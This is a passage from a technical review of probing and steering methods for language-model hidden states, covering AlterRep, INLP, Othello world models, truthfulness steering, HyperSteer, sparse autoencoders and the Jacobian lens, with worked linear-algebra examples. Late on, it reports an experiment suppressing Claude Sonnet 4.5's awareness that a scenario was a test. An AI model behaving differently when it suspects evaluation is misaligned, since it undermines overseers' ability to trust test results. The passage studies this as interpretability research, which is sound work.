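The ranking depends on the layer. In layers 1 to 9 all three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep, which led only in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM had the highest scores overall, in layer 4. Canby and colleagues think BERT may encode number less linearly in early layers, when many nonlinear steps remain, whereas by the last layer the information that determines the output has to be linearly readable. No method was reliable in every layer, so a defence of probes has to rely on different probes at different layers.

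The experiment also measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb form. Unedited, BERT gives the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 98.6 per cent of test sentences. This accuracy fell by nearly 100 percentage points at most settings when AlterRep edited the final layer. BERT then gave the incorrect form the higher probability almost every time, as it should if the subject's number had changed, whereas mere damage would have left accuracy at around 50 per cent. The probes used for these edits were trained only on number labels, yet for this property their directions were close enough to the ones BERT uses that pushing along them reversed its output.

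More reliable edits tended to change BERT's choices more, which Canby and colleagues take as evidence that their reliability score is meaningful. But most of that trend comes from completeness. The gradient methods changed the verb most often at strengths above their most reliable setting, where they also did the most harm to the other noun's number. Canby and colleagues also measured the trend at the final layer, where so little computation remains that an edit is almost certain to affect the verb. Layer 4, where the edits scored best, would have been a more informative test.

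### Probes that pick up a correlated property

Canby and colleagues were partly answering *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022), which argues that a probe will often learn the wrong direction even under ideal conditions. Researchers agree that a probe will use a correlated property if this makes it more accurate, but Kumar and colleagues prove that it can do so even when this does not improve its accuracy.

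Their example uses gender and profession. In a simple version with invented numbers, the first number in each hidden state encodes gender and the second encodes profession. The training examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1) for one gender, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) for the other. The sign of the first number always gives the gender, so the ideal probe direction is (1, 0). The nearest examples are then 1 away from the boundary.

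A support vector machine, however, finds the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. Along the direction (1, 1)/√2, all four examples are 1.41 from the boundary, so the machine selects that direction. The resulting probe for gender gives profession equal weight, because profession lines up with gender in the two examples closest to the ideal boundary, though not in the other two. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution on perfectly separable data if trained long enough.

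Two people with the same profession but different genders might have the hidden states (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Projecting out the probe direction, as INLP does, changes these to (1, −1) and (−2, 2). A classifier that uses only profession gave both people the same answer before the edit but now gives them opposite answers, so an operation meant to remove gender has made a fair classifier depend on it. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo this kind of mixing, and that enough rounds can erase everything in the hidden state.

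They then tested INLP on classifiers built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. For each task they trained a "clean" classifier on examples in which the unwanted property never varied, so the classifier had no reason to use the property and removing it should have made no difference. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted property was the presence of words like "never" and "nobody". INLP lowered that classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the task label and the property label were correlated in the data for INLP's probes. On two Twitter tasks, with the tweet author's gender and race as the unwanted properties, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

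Stopping INLP early isn't a safe remedy. In a synthetic task with sentence length as the unwanted property, Kumar and colleagues halted INLP when task accuracy began to drop. In one case, changing the sentence length at that point shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

This weakens Elazar and colleagues' method, which treats a drop in accuracy after a property is removed as evidence that the model was using that property. Their comparison with random deletions doesn't solve the problem, because random directions don't single out the correlated property. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any probe-based method will fail in similar ways.

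Canby and colleagues reply that the worst failures come from removal methods. In their experiment, INLP, a removal method, scored 0.46, while AlterRep scored 0.83 using the same classifiers. They think removal scores badly because the validation probes never saw a subject without grammatical number in training, so their outputs for such subjects may not mean much.

I would expect a reader of the table above to be only half persuaded.

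Kumar and colleagues object to collateral damage, which selectivity measures. INLP scored slightly higher on selectivity than AlterRep (0.78 against 0.72) and about twice as high as the gradient methods, but it did worse on completeness. A tilted probe direction also affects counterfactual edits. In the invented example, reflecting (3, 1) across the probe's boundary gives (−1, −3), which switches the person's profession along with the gender.

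Canby and colleagues also object that critics had shown these failures only in models that could be retrained to use the property again. This objection doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues, who kept the task classifier frozen in their main experiments. A better defence is that, in the critics' own results, the contradiction classifier did not collapse once the two labels were uncorrelated. So balancing the data can help if the researcher knows which correlation to look for. Other proposals use the geometry of the hidden states to correct the direction, or restrict what the probe may learn.

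### Editing the board in an Othello model

The most striking successes come from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on discs all over the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million random games, written only as lists of moves such as "C4". The model was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

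Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the figure of about 27 per cent for probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong. To change a disc's colour, Li and colleagues followed the nonlinear probe's gradient, much as PGD does. They had to repeat the edit in five successive layers because each layer partly restores the original board by drawing on earlier moves, which still reflect it.

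The score compares the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions and counts the wrong moves plus the missing ones. Over 1,000 test positions, the unedited model averaged 2.68 errors relative to the edited board, and the edits cut this to 0.12. Every wrong move in the top N leaves out a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and after the edits the top N predictions must have been entirely correct in at least 94 per cent of cases. On boards that no legal game could produce, average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

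Linear probes turned out to work too, with different labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear accuracy rose from 75 per cent at best to 99.6 per cent. The model evidently tracks "mine" and "yours", and since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. No single direction can stand for "black" throughout. Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board simply by adding a probe direction to the hidden state at every layer:

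| Edit | Errors without the edit | Gradient of a nonlinear probe | Adding a linear probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty an occupied square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a real but less complete effect.

These results are hard to explain if probe directions merely correlate with what the model uses. The probes were trained only on the contents of squares, not on which moves were legal. Yet after an edit to one square, the model produced nearly all the legal moves for the new board. An edit computed from output tokens could raise the logits of the same moves, but it would not show whether the model derives them from a board.

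The conditions were unusually favourable, though. A short program can label every square of every position without error, and Nanda and colleagues drew on 3.5 million games, although their probes converged after about 100,000 samples. The board also matters to every prediction this model makes. Even here, whether a linear probe worked depended on the choice of labels, and the obvious choice was the wrong one. The board representation also doesn't explain everything the model does, since late in the game the model often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven kinds of language model and reports up to 99 per cent accuracy at matching moves to board positions without supervision. This is better evidence that the board representation exists than that editing it works.

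### Steering towards correct answers

Truth is much less precisely defined than the colour of a disc. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted the direction on 200 questions and added it at every token while the model answered the other 617. As controls, they used a random direction and one perpendicular to the learned direction.

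On Qwen2-7B, the error rate without steering was 56 per cent. It rose to 61 per cent with the strongest push away from correctness and fell to 52 per cent with the strongest push towards it. Cho and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more models. The figures below are the drop in error rate, in percentage points, between the two extremes:

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Direction at right angles |
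|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The two Qwen models and the smallest Llama show a clear effect, but Gemma does not. In Gemma, the control direction, at right angles to the learned one, changed the error rate more than the learned direction did, and with the opposite sign. A change of 2.8 points is also only about one standard error if the two runs count as independent samples of 617 questions. The scoring is crude too, because it counts an answer as correct if it shares more words with the reference correct answers than with the incorrect ones, so a change in wording could pass for a change in accuracy.

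Even the clear effects are small compared with how well the probes detect correctness. On Qwen2-7B, a probe ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 94 per cent of the time, but the best steering lowered the error rate of 56 per cent by only about 4 percentage points.

It is also uncertain how many of these results belong to probes at all. For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues say that they steered with the weight vector of a logistic regression probe. For the other five models they describe "the same protocol" but name a direction from partial least squares (PLS), and their table of results applies that label to all six. PLS looks for the direction along which hidden states vary most closely with the labels. For a yes-or-no label, the covariance with coordinate j of the hidden state is

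cov(hⱼ, y) = p(1 − p) · (average of hⱼ for correct answers − average of hⱼ for incorrect answers)

where p is the share of correct answers. The first PLS direction is therefore the mean difference, apart from any rescaling of the coordinates beforehand. If that is the direction Cho and colleagues used, five of the six results show that a mean difference can steer a model, and only the one for Qwen2-7B is evidence about a probe's weight vector.

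## What each property costs in labels, and which methods avoid the cost

Cho and colleagues steered with either a probe's weights or a mean difference, and both methods needed answers already labelled as correct or incorrect. Khorasani and colleagues object to this dependence because every new property needs its own supervision and its own training. These two requirements grow at very different rates.

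Suppose a researcher wants to edit 50 properties at any of 32 layers in 4 models. A probe reads one property at one layer of one model, so the researcher needs 50 × 32 × 4 = 6,400 probes. But the labels usually describe the sentence, so the same ones work for every layer and model. For example, "The keys on the table" has a plural subject whichever model processes it. The researcher therefore needs only 50 labelled datasets, one per property. Properties of the model itself, such as whether it can answer a question correctly, need new labels for each model. If all 50 properties were of this kind, the researcher would need 200 datasets.

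### Why fitting is cheap

Running a sentence through a model once produces hidden states at every layer, and a researcher can save these and fit all the probes on the saved copies. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, the states for 10,000 labelled examples take up about 2.6 gigabytes.

A linear probe on these states has 4,097 parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion. By the usual estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, Llama needs about 320 billion operations to process a 20-token sentence. Training 32 linear probes on that sentence, one per layer, with 100 passes over the data as in Khorasani and colleagues' experiments, adds about 52 million operations, or about 0.02 per cent. Nonlinear probes with 256 hidden units, one of the sizes they tried, would add about 4 per cent. Their version of AlterRep keeps 32 INLP directions,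 which would take 32 rounds of linear probes and add about 0.5 per cent.

Testing the edits takes much more computation than fitting the probes, because every combination of sentence, layer and strength needs its own run. With 1,000 test sentences, 32 layers and 5 strengths, that is 160,000 runs for each property in each model. HDMI also requires these runs.

### Where labels come from

Labelling grammatical number took almost no new work, because linguists had already built a corpus of more than a million sentences. A short program could label the Othello boards. Labelling takes much more work when each label needs an expert's judgement, or when people disagree about what counts as an example. It also takes more work when the property tends to occur together with another one, because balancing the data, which helped in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, requires labels for both properties.

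Language models can now write the labelled examples. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways to control a model, using training data that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for 500 concepts. For each concept, DeepSeek wrote 72 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept. The request to DeepSeek determined each label in advance, so nobody had to read the 72,000 answers to label them.

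Such a label records what the prompt asked for, which may not be what DeepSeek wrote. The positive examples may also share some other feature, such as greater length, and a probe will use that feature if it helps. But a researcher can request pairs that differ only in the property being labelled, which are rare in ordinary text. For properties that are visible in a text, generated examples answer much of the objection about labelling cost. They help less with a property such as whether a model suspects that someone is testing it, since no writer can guarantee that a given passage will raise that suspicion.

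### What goes wrong with too few labels

Khorasani and colleagues saw unstable edits on Pythia-70M from probes with about 70 per cent accuracy, compared with more than 90 per cent on their other tasks. Accuracy improved when they moved examples from these probes' internal test set into the training set.

A simple model shows why a weak probe is a poor guide for editing. Suppose the hidden states for "singular" and "plural" form two round clouds of equal spread, and a probe's boundary runs midway between them. If its direction is at an angle θ to the best one, its accuracy is

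accuracy = Φ(a cos θ)

where a is half the distance between the centres of the clouds, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best direction gives 95 per cent accuracy, a is 1.64. A probe with 70 per cent accuracy then has cos θ = 0.32, which puts it 71 degrees away from the best direction. For every unit that an edit moves the hidden state along this probe's direction, it moves 0.32 units towards the other cloud and 0.95 units sideways, where it can disturb other properties.

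Low accuracy can also mean that the model barely encodes the property, and then more labels won't help. They did help in this experiment, so at least part of the problem was a shortage of data. Khorasani and colleagues give neither the improved accuracy nor the edits' scores before the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. They rightly say that HDMI's performance doesn't depend on the accuracy of such a probe. But their experiment shows a weakness of badly trained probes that they could remedy with data they already had.

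Yang and colleagues measured more directly how many labels steering needs. They trained each method on 6, 12, 36, 72 or all 144 labelled answers per concept, and calculated what share of the full-data improvement each smaller set recovered. The score combined how clearly the steered model's answers expressed the concept with how relevant and fluent they were. On Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference kept a relatively large share of its effect with a few examples, while several methods that train an intervention by gradient descent needed many more.

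Averages may hold up better than trained directions when data are scarce. In a space of several thousand dimensions, countless boundaries separate six examples perfectly, so six labels barely constrain which direction a probe learns. The mean difference requires estimating only two averages. But even if it keeps a large share of its effect with few labels, that effect is small. On Gemma-2-2B with all the data, steering with the mean difference raised the expression of the concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.31 for the best method in the same table. The table omits the linear probe's direction because it improved the combined score too little.

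### What the mean difference and HDMI still need

The mean difference needs the same labels as a probe, so it saves only the training, which was already cheap.

HDMI needs a source token and a target token for each case. For pronoun gender, the pair "he" and "she" can be used in every sentence, but for agreement the pair changes with the verb. Someone also has to know which token matches which value of the property. A dictionary of verb forms could supply much of this information for new text, so HDMI reduces the labelling needed for agreement.

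Checking an edit requires labels even if making it does not, because validation probes are trained on labelled data. A researcher who uses HDMI on 50 properties and wants completeness and selectivity scores for all of them still needs 50 labelled datasets, plus labels for whatever the edits should leave alone. Judging edits only by the model's next word would avoid this labelling, but it would not reveal damage to other properties.

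### HyperSteer: a steering vector from a written description

Another way to economise is to share the cost among many properties. A hypernetwork is a network whose output serves as parameters for another network. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained one that takes a written description, such as an instruction to answer in C++ syntax, and produces a steering vector for it:

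h′ = h + Δ(description, prompt)

The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with the later layers removed. It reads the description, and a small network converts its last hidden state into the vector Δ, which the researchers add to every token at layer 20. In the best version, the hypernetwork also attends to the steered model's hidden states for the user's prompt, so one description can yield a different vector for each prompt.

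During training, the steered model has to predict an example answer that fits the description. The gradient of the loss passes back through the steered model, whose weights stay fixed, and updates the hypernetwork.

Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 16,000 descriptions with 72 prompts each, or roughly 1.15 million examples. They tested it on 500 of those descriptions with new prompts, and on 500 new descriptions. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it fitted the description, how well it addressed the prompt and how fluent it was. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three grades.

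| Method | Gemma-2-2B: seen | Gemma-2-2B: unseen | Gemma-2-9B: seen | Gemma-2-9B: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and text of prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and model's hidden states | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for each description | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
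| Description turned into a prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The best version of HyperSteer scored higher on descriptions outside its training set than ReFT-r1 did with a separate training set for each description, although the two scores come from different sets of 500 descriptions. With HyperSteer, each new property needs only a one-sentence description instead of its own training set. But the abstract's claim that HyperSteer performs on par with prompting holds only for descriptions in the training set. On other descriptions, prompting scored about 0.15 higher on both models, and it needs no training data.

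HyperSteer moves the supervision into the hypernetwork's training set. At 72 examples per property, a researcher interested in 50 properties could label 3,600 examples directly. HyperSteer used 320 times as many. Its score on unseen descriptions rose only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training descriptions, so each further gain of the same size takes several times more data. Collecting that much data makes sense if many people share the result, but the vectors fit one layer of one model. Four models would need four hypernetworks, though all four can use the same training answers.

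HyperSteer accepts descriptions of any length, so a property doesn't need a one-word name. The property does have to be visible in the answer, because the loss depends only on the answer. "Reply in C++" meets this condition. "Represent the subject as plural" is a clear description, but a training example for it would need text in which the plural subject makes a difference. Sun and colleagues didn't test grammatical edits of that kind. In the best version of HyperSteer, Δ varies with the prompt, so it doesn't provide a single direction that a researcher could also use to read the property from a hidden state.

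### Sparse autoencoders: labelling after training

The descriptions for HyperSteer came from the features of sparse autoencoders, which learn directions from hidden states without any labels. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

f = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping the nonzero entries of f few and small. Each entry of f is a "feature", and the matching column of D is its direction. A researcher can add this direction to a hidden state to steer the model.

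Training an autoencoder takes far more computing than fitting a probe. An autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-sized hidden states has about 134 million parameters, and covering 32 layers in 4 models would take 128 autoencoders. Training produces thousands of unnamed directions. Usually a language model then writes a description of each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly. Supervision therefore comes after training instead of before, and it applies to whatever features the autoencoder learned.

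A researcher can find a feature for a given property by searching these descriptions, or by using labelled examples to identify the feature that best separates positives from negatives. Yang and colleagues tested both. Their labelled method picks the feature with the highest AUROC, which is the chance that the feature is more active on a random positive example than on a random negative one.

Selecting a feature should take fewer labels than training a direction from nothing, but a handful is too few. With six positive and six negative examples, a feature whose values were random would rank all the positives first with probability 1 in 924. Among 16,384 such features, about 18 would get a perfect score by luck. With twelve of each, the expected number falls below 0.01. (Real features are often exactly zero, which produces ties and makes lucky perfect scores rarer.)

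More labels can't help if a sparse autoencoder has no feature for the property. Sun and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders offer no control over which steering tasks they cover and no guarantee that any one vector works. In their comparison on Gemma-2-2B, features chosen using labelled examples had a steering score of 0.132, slightly below the 0.151 for features matched by description. Both scores come from favourable conditions, because the test concepts were descriptions of autoencoder features and so each had at least a nominal match. Yang and colleagues drew their 500 concepts from the same kind of list, so neither comparison measures how often a property that a researcher chooses would have no feature.

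### The Jacobian lens: a direction for every token

HDMI computes how a change in one hidden state would affect the logits in one sentence. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average such effects over many texts, to get directions that do not depend on the sentence. For each layer ℓ, their Jacobian lens uses the matrix

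J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a small change in the hidden state at token t changes the final hidden state at token t′, which is either the same token or a later one. The average is over token positions and 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix U gives UJ_ℓ, which has one row for each vocabulary token. The row for "spider" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later.

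A researcher can use a row of the unembedding matrix without any labels, either by taking its dot product with a hidden state, as with a probe, or by adding it to the hidden state to steer the model. If we ignore the normalisation before that matrix, subtracting the row for "is" from the row for "are" gives HDMI's first gradient step, averaged over many texts and extended to later tokens.

The lens needs one matrix per layer in each model, so covering 32 layers in 4 models takes 128 matrices, however many properties the researcher wants to edit. Each text requires one backward pass for each number in the hidden state, and each pass covers all layers. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, 1,000 texts would take about 4.1 million passes. That is roughly fifty times as much computing as running 50 datasets of 10,000 twenty-token sentences through the model once. But Gurnee and colleagues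 found that a lens built from only 10 texts beat two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to earlier hidden states, and the tuned lens trains a map from each layer to the model's output. With 10 texts, the lens would take about half as much computing as those 50 datasets.

Intervening along these directions can change a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the hidden states' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, it answered "6", though the prompt named neither animal. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

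In a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 exchanges worked, or 101 at double strength. The exchanges mostly failed when the original concept's direction was only weakly active beforehand. Number words did worst, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers in some other way or represent them along directions that don't match their tokens. The lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, where a researcher with labels can still fit a probe.

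### Properties without a single word

The lens has a direction for a property only if a single token names that property. It has none for "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. The two words appear separately, and a person has to recognise that they belong together. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot".

To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages and computed

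t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for word w, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states, and λI is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. This is the formula for a linear discriminant, one of the oldest kinds of linear classifier. The template lens is therefore a set of 12,700 probes, each trained to detect that the model is about to say a certain word, on examples that a language model wrote. It does what the original lens can't: exchanging the "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" directions changed the composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". Its accuracy held steady for words of up to four tokens, while that of the original lens dropped sharply. But each new word takes a few hundred passages, so the cost per property is back.

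A property can also be spread over many words. Gurnee and colleagues tried to remove Sonnet 4.5's awareness that a scenario was a test. From the tokens that the lens ranked highly, they chose 28, including "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation", and removed their directions. The share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Choosing 28 words is much less work than labelling thousands of examples, but it is still supervision, and a different person might choose different words. Part of the drop may also have occurred because those words became harder for the model to write, regardless of whether it still recognised the test.

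Grammar poses a different problem, because the lens can miss grammatical properties even when words for them exist. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same past-tense passage after two different questions. When the question was what word comes next, the model continued the passage correctly, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens. When the question was when the events took place, "past" did appear. They report the same pattern for British spelling and for grammatical number. Their example for number is less convincing, because the model continued a plural clause with "abstained", which would also fit a singular subject. The model can evidently use a grammatical property without activating the direction for its name.

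Sparse autoencoders may do better than the Jacobian lens on syntactic properties. Gurnee and colleagues found that most autoencoder features lie outside the space their lens covers, and that these are mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. A researcher can still use the lens to change the subject's number by subtracting the row for "is" from the row for "are", but this requires the same two tokens as HDMI.

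## Why a probe direction can differ from the direction that changes a concept

Even with unlimited free labels, Khorasani and colleagues' other objection would still apply: the boundary that a probe learns may not match the way the model encodes a property. The 37-degree angle in the invented two-number model was arbitrary, but there is a statistical reason to expect some such angle in practice, because the direction that best separates two classes of hidden states is usually not the direction in which the classes differ.

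Kumar and colleagues' gender probe was also tilted, but because gender was correlated with another property in its training examples. The tilt derived below appears even when the other property is statistically independent of the label.

### The direction that separates two classes best

Write Δ for the mean difference, here the average hidden state of plural examples minus the average of singular ones. A probe with weight vector w gives each hidden state the score w·h, so the average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δ. How widely the scores spread within a class depends on the within-class covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the hidden state among examples with the same label, and its other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. The variance of the score within a class is wᵀΣw. (Assume for simplicity that both classes have the same Σ.)

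A good probe keeps the average scores far apart and the spread around them small. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed choosing the w that maximises the ratio

F(w) = (w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum, the gradient of log F is zero, which means

Δ / (w·Δ) = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Both denominators are plain numbers, so Σw must point the same way as Δ. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives the Fisher discriminant:

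w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ

The inverse covariance shrinks the parts of Δ, the difference between the class means, that lie along directions where each class varies widely, and enlarges the parts along directions where each class varies little. The probe direction therefore tilts away from the directions of wide variation. It matches the direction of Δ only if Δ lies along a principal axis of the within-class spread, which is always true when the classes spread equally in every direction.

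Logistic regression leads to the same direction. If both classes are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the log-odds of "plural" are exactly linear in h, with coefficients Σ⁻¹Δ, and a logistic probe with enough data recovers them. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, set this out as a theorem about probes on hidden states. (They state it for a w of length 1. It does not hold in general under that restriction, but it does hold without it.)

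Real probes only approximate this direction, because a hidden state often has more numbers than the researcher has examples, and then the estimated Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by computing

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

which has the same form as the template lens. A small λ makes full use of the covariance, and a very large λ gives the mean difference, so the formula traces a path from one direction to the other.

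### A worked example

Let each hidden state have two numbers. The class averages are (1, 0) for plural and (−1, 0) for singular, so Δ = (2, 0), and the second number has the same average in both classes. Within each class, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Writing matrices row by row,

Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) · [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

The best probe direction is then proportional to (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from the mean difference.

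The second number can't be used on its own to predict the label, but it predicts the noise in the first. When it is 1, the first number is on average 0.9 above its class average. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number removes most of the noise, and the variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The class averages remain 2 apart, so each is now 2.29 standard deviations from the boundary instead of 1, and accuracy rises from 84.1 to 98.9 per cent.

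Now use the same direction to edit the average singular state, (−1, 0):

| Edit | Result | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Add the mean difference | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Add the probe direction until the score matches | (0.10, −0.99) | 1.00 |
| Add the probe direction until the first number matches | (1, −1.8) | 2.62 |

Adding the mean difference turns the average singular state into the average plural one. An edit along the probe direction that produces the same score moves the first number only 55 per cent of the way and lowers the second by one standard deviation. The result still looks like an ordinary plural state, since plural examples with a second number near −1 typically have a first number near 0.1. But if the second number encodes sentence length, the edit has changed the length along with the grammar. Pushing further until the first number is right gives (1, −1.8), which is no longer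 an ordinary plural state, since only about one plural example in 5,000 lies that far from the plural average.

The λ in Sadeghi and Becker's formula trades accuracy for a smaller tilt:

| λ | Direction | Angle from mean difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42° | 98.9% |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 94.5% |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 86.0% |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0° | 84.1% |

In ridge regression, the penalty on large weights appears in the formula in the same place as λ. This may be why a suitable penalty made Emneby and colleagues' probes so much better at steering.

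### Recovering the mean difference from a probe

Neuroscientists ran into the same difficulty with classifiers trained on brain recordings. The weights don't reliably show where a signal comes from, so a surgeon who relied on them could cut in the wrong place. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. One picks up a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first to remove the heartbeat, so its weights are (1, −1), although the second channel contains none of the brain signal. In another of the paper's examples, the channel without any information about the class gets twice the weight of the channel that has it.

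Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it extracts a signal from the data. They contrast it with an activation pattern a, which describes how the signal shows up in the data:

h = a·s + noise, where s = w·h

Here h is measured from its overall average, and the noise is uncorrelated with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives

a = Σ_h w / (wᵀΣ_h w)

where Σ_h is the covariance of all the hidden states together, whatever their label. If a share p of the examples is plural, then Σ_h = Σ + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ. Putting in the Fisher discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹Δ, leads to

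Σ_h w = (1 + p(1 − p) ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) Δ

The term in brackets is a single number, so multiplying the covariance by the probe direction gives a multiple of the mean difference. In the worked example with equal classes, Σ_h is [2, 0.9; 0.9, 1], and multiplying it by the probe direction (1, −0.9) gives (1.19, 0).

So a researcher can convert a good probe into a mean difference without seeing the labels again. Haufe and colleagues warn that the pattern is only as reliable as the filter it comes from, so an overfitted probe won't yield a clean pattern. The pattern describes how a signal appears in recordings, and its derivation doesn't cover what happens downstream when someone alters the data.

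### A truth direction with a neighbour

Marks and Tegmark consider a similar case for language models, in which a model represents the truth of a statement along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. The unrelated feature varies independently of truth. Logistic regression tilts the probe away from the truth direction to reduce that feature's interference with the score. Subtracting the mean activation of false statements from that of true statements, however, gives the truth direction, because the unrelated feature has the same average in both groups and cancels out.

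The worked example fits this explanation. Most of its noise lies along (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the truth direction, if that is (1, 0), and 87 degrees from the probe direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such overlaps between directions may be typical of deep networks. If a model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

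They recommend the mean difference as the candidate for the truth direction, and Σ⁻¹Δ for classifying new statements from the same source as the training data. For statements from other sources they use the mean difference again, since the pattern of noise may have changed. In the worked example, if the correlation in the new data were −0.9 instead of 0.9, the accuracy of the tilted probe, Σ⁻¹Δ, would fall from 98.9 to 70.5 per cent, while the mean difference would still get 84.1 per cent.

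### A probe is a function, not a displacement

A more abstract argument, which does not involve noise, raises the same suspicion. A probe is a function that takes a hidden state and returns a number. A steering vector is a displacement, the difference between two hidden states. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so a program can add either one to a hidden state, but they transform differently when the coordinates change.

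Recording the second number of each hidden state in units a tenth of the size makes that number ten times larger. A displacement of (1, −0.9) becomes (1, −9), while a probe with weights (1, −0.9) becomes (1, −0.09), since a smaller weight on a larger value gives the same score. Adding the probe's new weights to a hidden state in the new units is equivalent to adding (1, −0.009) in the old units, which is almost exactly along the mean difference. The change of units therefore changes the edit, even though the model and the probe's scores stay the same. Adding the mean difference gives the same edit in any units, because it rescales in the same way as the hidden states.

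Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that in two or more dimensions no rule can turn probes into nonzero displacements consistently under every such change of coordinates. Some changes move hidden states only along surfaces of equal probe score, so they keep the probe's weights w the same, but at least one of them alters any given displacement. A rule becomes possible only with an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Adding w to a hidden state amounts to choosing the Euclidean inner product, in which every coordinate counts equally.

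The objection applies to HDMI as much as to a probe, because HDMI also uses Euclidean length. The margin is a linear function of the hidden state, with weight vector u(are) − u(is). Adding that vector increases the margin most for an edit of a given length only if length is Euclidean.

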